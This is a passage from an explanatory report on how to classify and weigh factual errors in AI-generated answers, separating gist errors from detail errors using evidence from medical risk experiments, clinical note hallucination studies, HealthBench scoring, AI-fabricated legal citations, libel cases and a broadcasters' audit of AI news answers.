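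A developer could also improve its results by calling more errors minor. This is a serious concern if the developer runs the grader and doesn't publish a definition of a major error, as with GPT-5. Publishing the total error rate partly guards against this, because relabelling an error doesn't change the total. The share of claims with an error fell by 65% between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, so relabelling alone can't explain the improvement, but it could still explain why major errors fell further. Outsiders would need the grading instructions and a sample of graded answers to rule that out.

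Counting every error equally doesn't prevent manipulation either. If 4.5% of claims are wrong and errors occur independently, about 31% of answers with eight claims contain at least one error, compared with 17% of answers with four claims. A developer could therefore nearly halve the share of answers containing errors by halving the number of claims in each answer, without making any claim more reliable.

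The last objection is that small errors erode trust, so putting them in a separate category might encourage developers to ignore them. This criticism applies to the TREC nugget score, because an answer about golden parachutes could include an invented tax rate and still get full marks. It applies less to MQM, where minor errors still add to the penalty. With two published numbers, a developer that neglected detail errors would have a worse figure to report. A single rate for any error gives small mistakes more prominence, but it becomes uninformative as answers get longer. At the same 4.5% error rate, about 90% of answers with 50 claims would contain an error, and the figure would not show whether those answers had the wrong year or the wrong advice.

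## What experiments show about readers and errors

Readers often make the same decision with a wrong figure as with the right one, because they act on the gist of the figure rather than its exact value. They also miss some wrong details, even in their own field. Neither finding shows whether detail errors do less harm than gist errors, which depends on what people use an answer for.

### Decisions about risk

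In *Communicating Information Concerning Potential Medication Harms and Benefits*, Blalock, Sage and colleagues asked 999 people to imagine that a doctor had prescribed them a new drug for high cholesterol. Each person read one of three descriptions of its side effects (words alone, figures, or figures twice as high) and one of five descriptions of its benefits, then rated from 0 to 6 how likely they were to take the drug.

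Doubling the side-effect figures made no detectable difference to this rating or to five others, such as how safe the drug seemed. With about 333 people per description, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. But people who saw either set of figures were more willing to take the drug than people who read only words. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people who read only words take away the gist that the drug can cause serious harm, while people who see figures also learn that it rarely does.

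The doubling was small in absolute terms. The most serious side effect, severe muscle damage, went from 1 to 2 cases in 100,000. Blalock and colleagues accept that a higher risk might have produced a difference. By the implication test, a model that wrote 2 instead of 1 would make a detail error, because both figures imply "very unlikely". The result therefore supports only the claim that an error in a figure may not affect a decision if it leaves the gist unchanged.

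People were no more willing to take a drug that prevented 2,250 heart attacks and strokes per 100,000 patients than one that prevented 1,125. When the description instead gave the risk with and without treatment, doubling the benefit did make them more willing. Presumably the comparison helped them judge the size of the benefit.

Experts can also correct a figure without changing their decision. In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, Sacks, Dawes and colleagues (2016) gave 779 surgeons four cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. A random half also saw a risk calculator's estimate of the chance of serious complications or death. The table gives the surgeons' average estimates of the risk of operating.

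| Case | Calculator | Surgeons who saw it | Surgeons who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesenteric ischaemia (poor blood supply to the gut) | 25% | 43.7% | 64.6% |
| Gastrointestinal bleed | 38% | 47.7% | 53.4% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 14% | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| Appendicitis | 5% | 13.4% | 24.4% |

The calculator moved every estimate closer to its figure, by 21 percentage points in the first case. Yet averaged over the four cases, both groups rated their likelihood of recommending an operation at 3.7 out of 5.

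A later experiment found no sign of opposite shifts that cancel out in an average. In *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior*, 333 urologists considered six cancer cases with a visual display of the risks, with figures, or with neither. Their recommendations for surgery did not differ significantly between the groups in any case. But in some cases the risk information changed which services they would arrange before an operation, such as a heart or lung assessment. A wrong figure might therefore affect the preparations for surgery without changing the decision to recommend it.

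Evidence from flu vaccination points the same way but is weaker. In *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, 722 students and 185 other adults rated the vaccine's overall risks and benefits as none, low, medium or high. Among the adults with clear intentions, these two ratings correctly identified 93% of those who intended to get vaccinated and 85% of those who did not. For students, the figures were 82% and 57%. Percentage estimates of 11 specific risks did not significantly improve predictions for the adults once the model included the coarser measures. But the researchers asked for percentages only about risks, and perceived benefits predicted intentions better than perceived risks did. The study is also mainly correlational, so some people may have formed their view of the vaccine after deciding whether to get it.

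The Association for Psychological Science's *Fuzzy Thinking Gives Adolescents a Clearer View of Risk* describes a sex-education trial in which one group of adolescents received the usual detailed risk information plus simple summaries, such as that unprotected sex will most likely lead to pregnancy within a year. That group reported starting sex later and having fewer partners.

The detailed message in that account contains inconsistent figures. It gives a 1-in-12 chance of pregnancy from one act of unprotected sex and a chance of over 90% after a year of having sex once a month. If each month is independent, the yearly chance is 1 − (11/12)¹², or about 65%. One of the figures must be wrong, but pregnancy within a year is still more likely than not, so the simple message holds.

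### When figures do change choices

Numbers change readers' choices when they change the gist. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials in which people read a drug leaflet that gave the frequency of side effects in words or in numbers. Those who saw numbers were more willing to take the drug, by 1.45 points on a six-point scale for very common side effects, 0.90 for common ones and 0.39 for rare ones.

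*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, in which words made the risks of side effects seem much too large. On average, patients took "common" to mean 34.2% and "rare" to mean 18.0%, while those who saw the equivalent numbers estimated 8.1% and 2.1%. European guidelines define a rare side effect as one that affects fewer than 1 person in 1,000. A vague statement can therefore be true and still give readers the wrong gist, so a model may not always make an answer safer by making it less precise.

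A true number can mislead in the same way. In 1995, British media reports and letters to doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. A claim-by-claim check would have marked that figure as correct, but the absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, or about 1 more woman in 7,000. Büchter and colleagues recount that many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. *Medicines and society* (2025) reports that patients are often less likely to accept preventive medicines when they read the absolute benefit instead of the relative one.

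Readers do not always absorb a number they are shown. In the trials that reported it, only 9% to 50% of the people who received a numerical risk gave the correct figure shortly afterwards. Readers of a chatbot's answer will often fail to absorb a number in it, whether the number is right or wrong.

### Which errors readers notice

People can discount an error only if they notice it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten scientists and engineers who had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written and asked 12 questions about them. A system built on Mixtral, an old open model, retrieved passages from the papers and wrote the answers. The experts first commented freely on the answers, then went through them again with a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors.

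The table shows how many of the ten experts identified each problem. The last column appears to count only experts who had not already raised that problem.

| Problem | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right general ideas, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Misses the paper's main point | 8 | 1 |
| Answers a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Invents citation details | 1 | 8 |

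Invented citation details included false author names, journals and page numbers. The one expert who spotted them unprompted did so by chance, after noticing mistakes in their own name. The gain from the checklist is less certain than it appears in the table, because the accompanying text mentions only five experts who found such errors using the checklist. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the experts did not know that models invent citations, and that checking references takes too long in a timed session.

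The experts did check numbers, tables and equations against their papers, and eight of them caught wrong details without help. They missed the details that they did not usually check. They also seldom remarked when an answer addressed a different question, which is an error in the main point. Someone who asked how diffractive optics are made got an account of their properties and uses, and commented, "Most everything here is true, but none of it is how they're made."

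These counts are not detection rates, since nobody established how many errors of each type the answers contained. The checklist also always came second, so some of the gain may come from rereading the same answers. And because these readers were checking answers about their own papers, someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar paper would probably miss many of the wrong details they caught.

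Ordinary readers often judge an answer by its appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, all of which can hide factual errors. An invented reference may therefore go unnoticed and also make the claims around it more believable.

To compare gist errors and detail errors fairly, researchers would plant one or the other in the same answer and see which one readers catch. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) reports an experiment with gist errors only. Its 24 participants judged 15 GPT-5 answers, each 42 to 150 words long, to critical-thinking questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had made the final conclusion wrong and left the reasoning intact. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a wrong date or name would be harder to spot.

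### Reliance on a wrong answer

*Confirmation bias* (2025) measures how far people follow a model that gets the main point wrong. Participants rated their confidence in each of two possible answers to a question before and after discussing it with a language model. They moved less towards the model's guess when it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect its errors. But there was no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone.

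The researchers read the 72 conversations in which the participant chose the right answer although the model's guess was wrong, to find out why. In six, the participant had learned nothing useful, even about how reliable the model was. Four other people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one broke the rules by consulting an outside source, and one already knew the answer. At least 12 of the 72 successes therefore had little or nothing to do with noticing the model's error.

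With only two possible answers, a wrong guess is always a gist error. The experiment also measures reliance on the current answer rather than trust in later ones. To find out whether a small error reduces trust in a model as much as a large one, researchers would have to randomly assign readers to see one or the other, then measure how readily they accept the next answer. They would also need to record whether each reader noticed the error, because readers have no reason to trust the model less after an error they missed. For example, a reader who never checks citations could keep trusting a model that invents them, while one who finds their own name misspelled might start to doubt everything else.

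### Do detail errors matter less, or more?

The decision experiments suggest that detail errors matter less than gist errors, because people act on the gist. The experiment with scientists suggests that some detail errors matter more, because readers overlook them. Both can be true, since an error does harm only if someone overlooks it and acts on it.

Whether false citations or wrong conclusions have more effect can depend on who is reading, as some invented rates show. If readers overlook 80% of false citations and act on 5% of those they overlook, 40 out of 1,000 false citations would affect what somebody does. If they overlook 20% of wrong conclusions and act on 90% of those, 180 out of 1,000 wrong conclusions would. But if the readers are researchers who copy 90% of the references they do not question, the number of false citations that have an effect rises to 720, four times the number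 of wrong conclusions.

The evidence favours treating detail errors as the lesser problem for people who want only the gist, but not for people who reuse the details. Fuzzy-trace theory includes an exception for tasks that require precise information, and measuring out a dose is one of them. The cholesterol experiment is no reason to think that a patient told to take 50 mg of warfarin would act as if the answer had said 5 mg.

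Laboratory tasks may be misleading evidence for both halves of this argument. The participants in the cholesterol experiment earned 50 cents and had no drug to take. In nine of the ten leaflet trials, people imagined being ill, and none of the ten trials followed up with participants. Someone with a real prescription might reread the figures or ask a pharmacist about them. Still, interviews with emergency surgeons in *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* suggest that the gist can also matter more than the exact figure in practice. One surgeon, who already knew that an operation was dangerous, asked, "if the risk calculator spit out 30%, what am I gonna do different?" But surgeons' recollections of their own decisions are weaker evidence than records of what they did.

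People who judge answers in an experiment know that their task is to look for mistakes, and nearly half of the answers in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* contained one. Someone using a chatbot at work sees errors less often and is usually trying to get something else done, so they may catch a smaller share of them. But they may catch a larger share if a mistake would harm their finances or health and they have time to check.

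## Which errors do harm in medicine

Clinicians have checked model-written notes line by line and graded the errors by the harm they could do to a patient. The errors they call serious include both wrong conclusions and wrong details, and the grade seems to depend on how the next doctor or therapist would act on the statement.

### False and missing statements in clinical notes

An AI scribe turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note for the medical record. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write such notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, then looked for relevant statements that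 the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

| | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Of these, major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7%) |

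Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true error for error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A metric of factual precision alone would have missed about three-quarters of the major errors.

Hallucinations and omissions also tended to affect different parts of the note. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), which sets out what patients and colleagues should do next, followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These percentages make sense only as shares of all 191 hallucinations, so about 40 of the 84 major ones were in the plan. Major omissions mostly concerned the patient's current problem (55%) or their medical, medication, family and social history (35%). Only 10% concerned explanations and the plan.

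Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, in which the note denied a clinically relevant fact. The rest mixed up topics or gave a condition a cause that nobody had stated. Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about the negations, which appeared mostly in the plan section of the note. A reader who was not at the consultation may be unable to tell which of two contradictory statements is true.

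The overall rate of 1.47% is an average over very different set-ups, so it does not describe any one product. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of atomic facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. The 25 notes written this way had 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for a structured prompt without the extraction step. This experiment produced 28% of all the hallucinations in the study.

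Over four versions of a prompt that made GPT-4 fill in fixed fields, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and hallucinations from 4 to 3. The later versions told the model to be "ultra-precise" and to avoid general terms, so asking for more specific notes did not obviously produce more hallucinations. But the prompts changed in several ways at once, and the samples were small. Even with no major omissions in 25 notes, the true rate could be as high as about one note in nine. GPT-4 is also an old model, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline prompts.

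### How clinicians grade severity

A major error could lead to anything from an unnecessary test to a death. Asgari and colleagues therefore also graded the major errors on a five-level scale inspired by the certification of medical devices. The level depends on the injury and on how many patients it affects:

| Possible harm | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity | Major | Catastrophic |
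| Severe injury with recovery expected soon, or severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |
| Minor injury without recovery expected soon, or significant psychological trauma | Significant | Considerable |
| Minor injury with recovery expected soon, or inconvenience | Minor | Significant |

They combine this level with how often the error occurs, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%), to estimate the risk. This lets them compare an error that could kill but almost never occurs with a common error that causes inconvenience. However, the frequency covers only how often the error appears in a note, not the chance that a clinician will notice it before acting on it.

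Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, graded errors only as major or minor. They checked 11 summaries, drafted by a commercial AI service at a hospital in Kyoto, against the patients' records. An error was major if it could cause problems in managing the patient, for example in planning rehabilitation or handing over care. Nine of the 11 drafts contained at least one error. There were 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and one omission, also major.

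Five of the six fabrications were major. They included comorbidities (additional illnesses) that the patient did not have and unsupported diagnoses that the service had inferred from symptoms. Another 12 hallucinations were contextual, which typically meant presenting an old measurement or level of assistance as current. Only five of those were major. An out-of-date value can be harmless or can lead a therapist to plan the wrong exercises, so the type of error did not determine its severity.

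The drafts averaged almost one major hallucination each, compared with about one for every five notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues. Nakano and Imura advise caution with such comparisons because the language, source material and AI system differed. Their sample was also very small, and they did all the grading themselves.

Other studies use measures that are harder to interpret. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, from 2024, model-written notes averaged 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety, and physicians' notes averaged 4.50. The gap suggests that the physicians' notes were safer, but an average cannot show whether many notes were slightly worse or a few were dangerous. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* uses a three-point scale to rate the harmfulness of advice on treating strokes.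 Diaz (2026), in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, describes a study in *Nature* that found safety gaps in 17% of a Google health agent's summaries. These three measures cannot be put on a common scale, because a low safety rating, a harmful recommendation and a safety gap are different things.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, which tests how well models answer health questions, builds clinical judgment into the score before any model answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 scenarios with about 48,000 grading criteria, and GPT-4.1 does the scoring. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, and the grader decides whether the response meets it. In a sample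 conversation about insulin from UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a response gets 5 points for explaining why the patient needs the drug.

An invented set of criteria for that conversation shows what the points do. Suppose a response gets 5 points for explaining why the patient needs insulin, 7 for describing the signs of low blood sugar and 8 for saying when to test for it. It loses 10 points for giving a dangerously high dose. If the score is the points earned divided by the 20 positive points available, then:

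- a response that does everything right scores 100%;
- a response that leaves out the reason for the drug scores 75%;
- a response that covers all three topics but gives ten times the right dose scores 50%;
- a response that covers all three topics but gives the wrong year for the discovery of insulin scores 100%.

Positive points can therefore reflect importance and negative points severity, so a dangerous detail can lower the score more than a missing explanation. But the score depends on what the doctors anticipated. Without a criterion about the dose, the third response would also have scored 100%, unless a general criterion about accuracy applied.

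OpenAI now prefers HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians' questions, because gains on it better predict gains on other health tests. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of OpenAI's models. The first two columns of scores are adjusted for length.

| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | HealthBench without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 57.7 | 63.1 |
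| GPT-5.1 | 39.6 | 50.9 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 56.5 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 58.3 | 56.9 |

Scores on HealthBench Professional rose by 18.5 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, while scores on the original HealthBench hardly changed. OpenAI believes the original is approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which inconsistencies in the test hide any further improvement.

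The length adjustment matters because a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria that earn points. On the original test, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters and Astra's averaged 1,760. Without the adjustment, GPT-5.1 would beat Astra by more than seven points. Weighting the criteria by importance did not remove the incentive to write more.

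A HealthBench score cannot show how often a model gives dangerous advice. A model that leaves out useful explanations and one that sometimes gets a dose wrong could both score 65.

### Serious errors of both kinds

None of these studies appears to report how many of its serious errors were gist errors and how many were detail errors. Readers can still sort published examples once they choose the question the text should answer. For a clinical note, a reasonable question is what is wrong with the patient, what clinicians have done and what should happen next.

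The examples below come from four sources. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes drafts by an AI scribe in a cardiology clinic. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* covers calls about people with heart attacks. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers reports on the removal of blood clots after a stroke, and *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* covers simulated interviews about the medicines people take. The sorting and the possible consequences are this report's own, and not all of these errors received a clinical grade.

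| Error | Kind | What a reader might do |
|---|---|---|
| A cardiology note advises the patient to continue chemotherapy, after the patient only described their history of cancer | Gist | Assume that the cardiologist approved the treatment |
| A summary says a successful stroke procedure was unsuccessful | Gist | Consider repeating it |
| A summary says a patient received a drug that the doctor had only considered | Gist | Withhold a dose that the patient needs |
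| A summary puts the treated blood vessel on the wrong side | Detail | Look for the damage on the wrong side |
| A medication list has solifenacin/tamsulosin instead of dutasteride/tamsulosin | Detail | Prescribe the wrong drug |
| A medication list has 160 mg instead of 145 mg | Detail | Prescribe about 10% too much |
| A record has the wrong date of birth | Detail | Fail to match the record to the patient |

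A medication history is meant to establish which medicines someone takes, so the wrong drug name would be a gist error. One record from the interviews about medicines also reversed a finding by listing no known allergies for someone allergic to prawns.

Detail errors can be very common in summaries of this kind. Of the hallucinations about stroke procedures, 45% gave the wrong side and another 31% gave the wrong vessel. Of the 36 false entries in the medication histories, nine were dates of birth, eight were drug names and eight were strengths or forms of a drug. The histories contained only 46 errors of any kind, including omissions, among 2,160 entries.

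The Kyoto study comes closest to counting major errors by kind. If unsupported illnesses are gist errors and out-of-date values are detail errors, its ten major hallucinations include five of each. This split is rough, because a value such as a patient's current level of assistance can be the main point of a rehabilitation summary.

In these examples, the severity of an error depends on how someone uses the fact. Hospitals use dates of birth to identify patients, so a wrong one could attach a test result to the wrong person. The side of the body may not matter to whether a stroke procedure worked, but it becomes critical if a surgeon has to operate again. As with the tenfold warfarin dose, one wrong detail can make an otherwise correct document dangerous.

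An error can also do more harm when it looks plausible. The cardiology scribe turned *pantoprazole*, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care, and *nebivolol*, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A clinician would probably notice either error. But 160 mg looks like any other dose, so a reader without the original prescription has little reason to question it. Counting wrong words does not show how dangerous the errors are. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that a low word error rate in speech recognition can conceal dangerous made-up content.

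A model can get the details right and still reach the wrong conclusion. In one failure in the study of stroke advice, the model identified the relevant details but invented something that led it to the wrong recommendation. An evaluator who checked only the doses, dates and names would have missed this error.

### Potential harm and observed injury

All these grades rate the harm an error could do, not actual injuries. Asgari and colleagues used mock consultations, so there was no patient to harm. In Kyoto, the errors were in drafts that therapists had to check and correct before finalising. Even with this checking, the median time to produce a summary fell from 23 minutes to 10. But Nakano and Imura did not measure how reliably the therapists checked the drafts, so nobody knows how many of the ten major hallucinations would have remained in the final summaries.

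To connect errors with injuries, researchers would have to compare signed records with what was said or measured, then trace what clinicians did because of each remaining error. Few have attempted even the first step. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. Reported hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, but without severity grades, readers cannot tell whether a system with a higher rate is more dangerous.

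A grade also depends on the safeguards the grader assumes. A pharmacist may query a wrong dose in a hospital note, but someone who asks a chatbot at home may have nobody to check the answer. The same wrong dose of the same drug could therefore deserve a higher grade at home.

When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Most of the major errors in the study as a whole were omissions, so it is unclear which notes would have been safer for patients.

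## Which errors do harm in law, news and science summaries

The harm a detail error does in law depends on the branch of law. A lawyer can have to pay a penalty for a quotation that a language model invented, even after winning the case. A publisher sued for libel may owe nothing for a wrong date or figure if the damaging part of the story is true. News and science have their own harmful errors. A summary of a scientific paper, for example, can mislead even if all its numbers are correct.

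### Invented cases and quotations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material AI made up. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. A case normally qualifies only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

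Many entries do not involve a punishment. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and found that 1,492 of its 2,184 entries were from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of those and lawyers for 587. Of the lawyers' entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

Charlotin's labels include fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented material. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a man suing an airline used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six nonexistent decisions, complete with quotations. Charlotin records ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations in the case. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Social Science Space, fabricated citations were the most common type of error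 in court incidents up to mid-December 2025, though misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

These labels do not match the division between gist and detail. For a question about what the law says, the table shows when each error would still leave the answer right, and gives a check that would catch the error. All the checks except the one for quotations come from *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project.

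| Error | Detail error if | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Real cases support the same point | Looking up the citation |
| False quotation from a real case | The case makes the same point in other words | Searching the text of the decision |
| Real case misdescribed | Other cases support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| Real case since overturned | The rule survives in later decisions | A citator, which tracks what later courts did with a case |
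| Strong argument left out | (an omission, so neither kind) | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

A judge also has to ask whether the cited authority exists and supports the argument as strongly as the lawyer claims. In US federal courts, and in Delaware under a similar rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal contentions have a basis in existing law. The judge in *Mata* wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". An invented case fails this test completely, even if real cases make the same point.

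### A correction that removed only the quotation marks

The Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026) began as a dispute over whether one side had to pay the other's legal fees in advance. On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief defending a ruling in their favour. Five days later the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not checked the citations before filing.

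He also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks around the erroneous statements of law but kept the statements. One was that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries (people legally bound to act for others) almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. The brief attributed this to *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real decision about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit that does not contain this idea. He then wrote to the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

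Removing the quotation marks is a sensible way to correct a detail error, because if only the exact words are wrong, the remaining paraphrase is still true. In this brief, the paraphrase was also false. For a judge who wanted to know what *Perconti* decided, the brief had made a gist error, and removing the quotation marks made it harder to spot.

The AI errors did not change who won. On 2 February the court ruled for the plaintiffs on the fee dispute and left the question of the errors open. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself, although he had chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. It spared the firm, which required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. A metric that checked only whether the brief argued for the correct result would have passed it.

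A penalty's size is a poor measure of how serious the model's error was, because courts also punish lawyers for what they do afterwards. Vaquill AI notes that in *Fletcher v. Experian* a federal appeals court imposed $2,500 and said that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received less. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were cited to support. The court called this a coverup, and the recorded total, which may include the other side's fees, was $110,204.38. The original errors in the two cases may have been equally easy to make.

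### Real cases that do not support the point

Software that searches a legal database before it writes should rarely invent a case, but it can still misstate what a real one says. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites this result as evidence that retrieval does not eliminate hallucinations.

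Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement about the law or cited a source that did not support what it said. The second condition covers answers that state the law correctly but cite the wrong source for it. The researchers also described recurring misreadings of cases. Some answers misstated a court's holding, the point it decided. Others attributed a party's argument to the court or gave a lower court's decision more authority than a higher court's.

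Mistaking a party's argument for the court's holding can reverse the gist of a case without inventing any names or quotations. Suppose a company argues that a contract is void and the court disagrees. A tool that attributes the argument to the court has the right case and parties, and perhaps the exact words, but gives the lawyer the opposite of what the court decided.

The headline rates do not show how many errors were of this kind, because they count false statements of law and unsupported citations together. They also describe tools from 2024, but newer models still have the problem. Hicks describes a 2026 test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The models also conceded points that their client did not need to concede and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. These last two errors could lose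 a case even if a fact-checker found nothing false in the brief.

### When the law excuses a wrong detail

Libel law makes a similar distinction. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson accused the journalist Janet Malcolm of inventing quotations and attributing them to him. The US Supreme Court held that changing a speaker's words, even deliberately, does not make a quotation false in libel law unless it materially changes the meaning. More generally, under the substantial-truth doctrine, minor inaccuracies do not matter if the "gist" or "sting" of the damaging charge is true.

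Courts apply the substantial truth doctrine in defamation cases by comparing the published statement's effect on a reader with the effect the truth would have had. For example, a chatbot might say that an accountant was convicted in 2019 of stealing $12,000, when the conviction was in 2018 and the sum was $10,000. Both details are wrong, but correcting them would not improve readers' opinion of the accountant. If a jury had acquitted the accountant, the word "convicted" would make readers think worse of the accountant than the truth would, even if the year and the sum were correct.

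This resembles the implication test, since "was convicted of stealing about $10,000" remains true despite both mistakes. But in libel law, an error's importance depends on how much it damages someone's reputation, whatever the user wanted to know. If someone asks only when the accountant left a firm, the chatbot might give the right date but add an invented conviction. The conviction is only a detail error relative to that question, but it causes all the harm to the accountant.

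The decision in *Walters v. OpenAI*, an early American libel case about a chatbot, did not depend on such a fine judgment. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was a hallucination.

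A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds, which Eric Goldman's blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) sets out:

- The output had no defamatory meaning. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, Georgia law asks whether a reader could reasonably take a statement as "describing actual facts". Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings and knew that it made things up.
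- Walters did not show that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in its position would have done differently, and the court found no actual malice, meaning knowledge that a statement is false or reckless disregard for whether it is.
- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he could not recover any other kind.

Substantial truth was not among the grounds, and would have been an odd defence because the sting of the accusation was false. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the information in a heading as "Obviously Erroneous". OpenAI won partly because the falsehood was so large, and the reader so wary, that nobody believed it. A subtler false accusation might have been more dangerous to both Walters and OpenAI.

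Two more recent cases may test the limits. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's libel suit against Google (Leonard, 2026, *Google Ordered to Defend Robby Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*). In September another judge let part of a suit by the author James Keene proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that Google's AI summaries said he was serving a life sentence, at one point for the murders of three women. One version also placed him in Butner, North Carolina. The wrong town would hardly matter if the rest were true, but Keene's complaint is about the sentence and the murders. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

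### What journalists found in AI answers about the news

A news organisation cares about both kinds of error, since it sells accurate reports and also lends its name to them. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The main categories were these:

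| Category | Answers with a significant problem | Gist or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | Mostly detail, if the news itself is right and only the attribution is wrong or missing |
| Accuracy | 20% | Either |
| Context | 14% | Usually an omission, so neither |

The journalists also checked whether answers separated opinion from fact and whether they added views the source had not expressed. The categories overlap. The rates of sourcing and accuracy problems add up to 51%, so at least 6% of answers must have had both.

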